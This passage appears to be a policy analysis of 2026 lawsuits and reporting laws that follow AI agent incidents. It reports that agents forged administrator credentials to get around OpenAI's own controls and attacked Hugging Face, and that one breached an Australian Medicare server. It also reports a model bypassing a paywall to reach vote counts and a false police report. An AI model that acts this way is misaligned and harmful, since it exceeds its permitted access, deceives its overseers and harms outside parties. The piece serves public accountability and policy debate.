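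In the lawsuit Bonta filed 48 days later, California alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew of. The state says OpenAI had supplied some public information, its own "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws.

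These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, asked OpenAI for comment, but the article contains no reply. OpenAI's earlier statements address part of the case, but not the complaint about the subpoenas. The company called the attack a "warning shot", published a technical report on it and admitted that weak handling of early warnings had contributed. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that models had improved faster than the company expected but that there were also "things internally that we can change".

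Seven weeks isn't long for a large subpoena. Companies often hand over documents in batches while their lawyers argue about the rest, and OpenAI evidently gave the state at least the figure of 80. But the kind of material matters more than the amount. An investigator needs OpenAI's internal records to find out when it learned of each incident, because messages to outsiders show only what it chose to tell them. Deleting those records would be legally dangerous, since fifteen states had already demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about Hugging Face.

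Such records could settle a dispute between California and OpenAI over when the company learned it had lost control. California states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned this only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI wrote in August that its own security alert on 19 July started the investigation, and that it then notified Hugging Face. Perhaps the alert revealed the activity inside OpenAI, and the public announcement of 16 July helped staff work out what else the agents had done. Emails between the two companies would probably show which company informed the other first.

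### A suit against five companies

The civil society groups Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco that November, under California's unfair competition law. They are seeking a court order rather than money. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the Hugging Face attack, then alleges that AI companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of similar events. Its examples include a false report to the Philadelphia police and a model that bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The news reports it cites attribute both to Anthropic's models.

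The groups mainly accuse the companies of building something they can't control, not of hiding it. The case matters here mostly because, if it goes ahead, the plaintiffs could demand incident records from all five companies. They also rely heavily on the companies' own warnings, including a passage in Anthropic's November securities filing about harm so large that insurers might be unable to cover it. Company lawyers will probably want future warnings to be blander as a result.

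### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 requires some AI companies to report incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and its Code of Practice specifies the deadlines.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and Code |
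|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or injury from a loss of control or from stolen model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | A list close to California's | Death, or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach |
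| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, up to 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
| What the public sees | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | An annual report by the state office | Nothing automatically |
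| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's reporting deadline starts when the company "determines" that an incident occurred. A company that spends two months deciding whether an event qualifies could therefore still report on time, even though the deadline looks like the strictest in the United States. California's deadline starts at discovery, which leaves less room for delay, though lawyers can argue about what counts as discovery.

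The company is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies for reporting, as with companies' voluntary promises to notify governments. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it investigates an incident and then analyses whether the law requires a report.

### The Medicare breach under each law

SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. The agent got past Australia's controls, but nothing suggests that it deceived OpenAI to do so. If the law had applied, the deadline would have been 27 August at the latest, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia.

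The RAISE Act wasn't yet in force, but the result would probably have been the same if it had been, because its list of incidents is very similar. A 72-hour deadline running from 12 August would have expired on 15 August.

The EU rules come closer to requiring a report, since hacking a government server sounds like a serious cybersecurity breach. The five-day deadline would have fallen on 17 August. But OpenAI would have had a good argument for not reporting. The model was internal, and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The server was also in Australia, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen personal data.

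Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, told Fortune that America's transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events". That seems right for the Medicare breach. It is less clear for the attack on Hugging Face, because agents forged administrator credentials to get around OpenAI's own controls, and a regulator could reasonably call that deception. If OpenAI reported the attack to California, the public wouldn't know, because SB 53 keeps the reports confidential.

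Even a report that met every deadline would have gone to an office in California, New York or Brussels. None of the three laws requires the company to tell the owner of the computer. A short rule could require a company whose agent enters someone else's system without permission to tell the owner within 72 hours of any employee finding out. The rule would apply without anyone having to decide whether the harm was serious.

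Australia may make AI incident reporting mandatory. In November it accepted 18 recommendations from a government review, one of which was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government didn't release the review's findings, possibly for security reasons, so Australians can't check whether the recommendations address what went wrong.

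### Whether punishment discourages disclosure

Companies will disclose less if disclosure gets them sued. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own old records, and California is now using the breach against it, whereas a company that never searched would have had nothing to admit.

Suppose a company finds an incident that nobody else knows about. Disclosing it would cost $50 million in lawsuits and lost business. If the company stays silent, there is a 10% chance that someone finds out and it has to pay the same $50 million plus a fine for concealment. Silence costs less on average unless the fine is more than $450 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million would make disclosure cheaper only if the chance of discovery were above 98%. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum would be $900 million, which would make disclosure cheaper if the company expected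 to be fined the full amount when caught.

Lawmakers can change that calculation without such large fines. If audits, logs and whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a fine of just over $50 million would be enough. Lawmakers could also reduce the cost of disclosing, but if they forgave every disclosed incident, a company could test dangerous models carelessly and avoid penalties by disclosing each accident.

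Aviation found a compromise after a crash that a warning might have prevented. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood the instructions for approaching an airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

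The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme for reporting safety incidents in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its staff remove the names and publish the lessons. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

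An AI version of aviation's scheme for reporting near misses could collect cases such as the 27 altered summaries from engineers at every company. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation. America has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so people in the industry could often guess which one a report described. The body running the scheme might have to combine several cases or wait a few months before publishing.

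NASA's scheme protects individual pilots and crew, but in most AI incidents the company would need the protection. Under a separate FAA programme, airlines can avoid a fine if they report a violation promptly, before the agency learns of it, and then fix the cause. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach before Australia had noticed it, but only after 29 days, which would be hard to describe as prompt.

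In aviation, confidential reporting has never replaced compulsory reporting. An airline whose plane crashes must notify federal investigators immediately, regardless of what its pilots have told NASA in confidence. An AI agent that breaks into a government's server has already harmed someone outside the company, so the company should have to report the break-in too.
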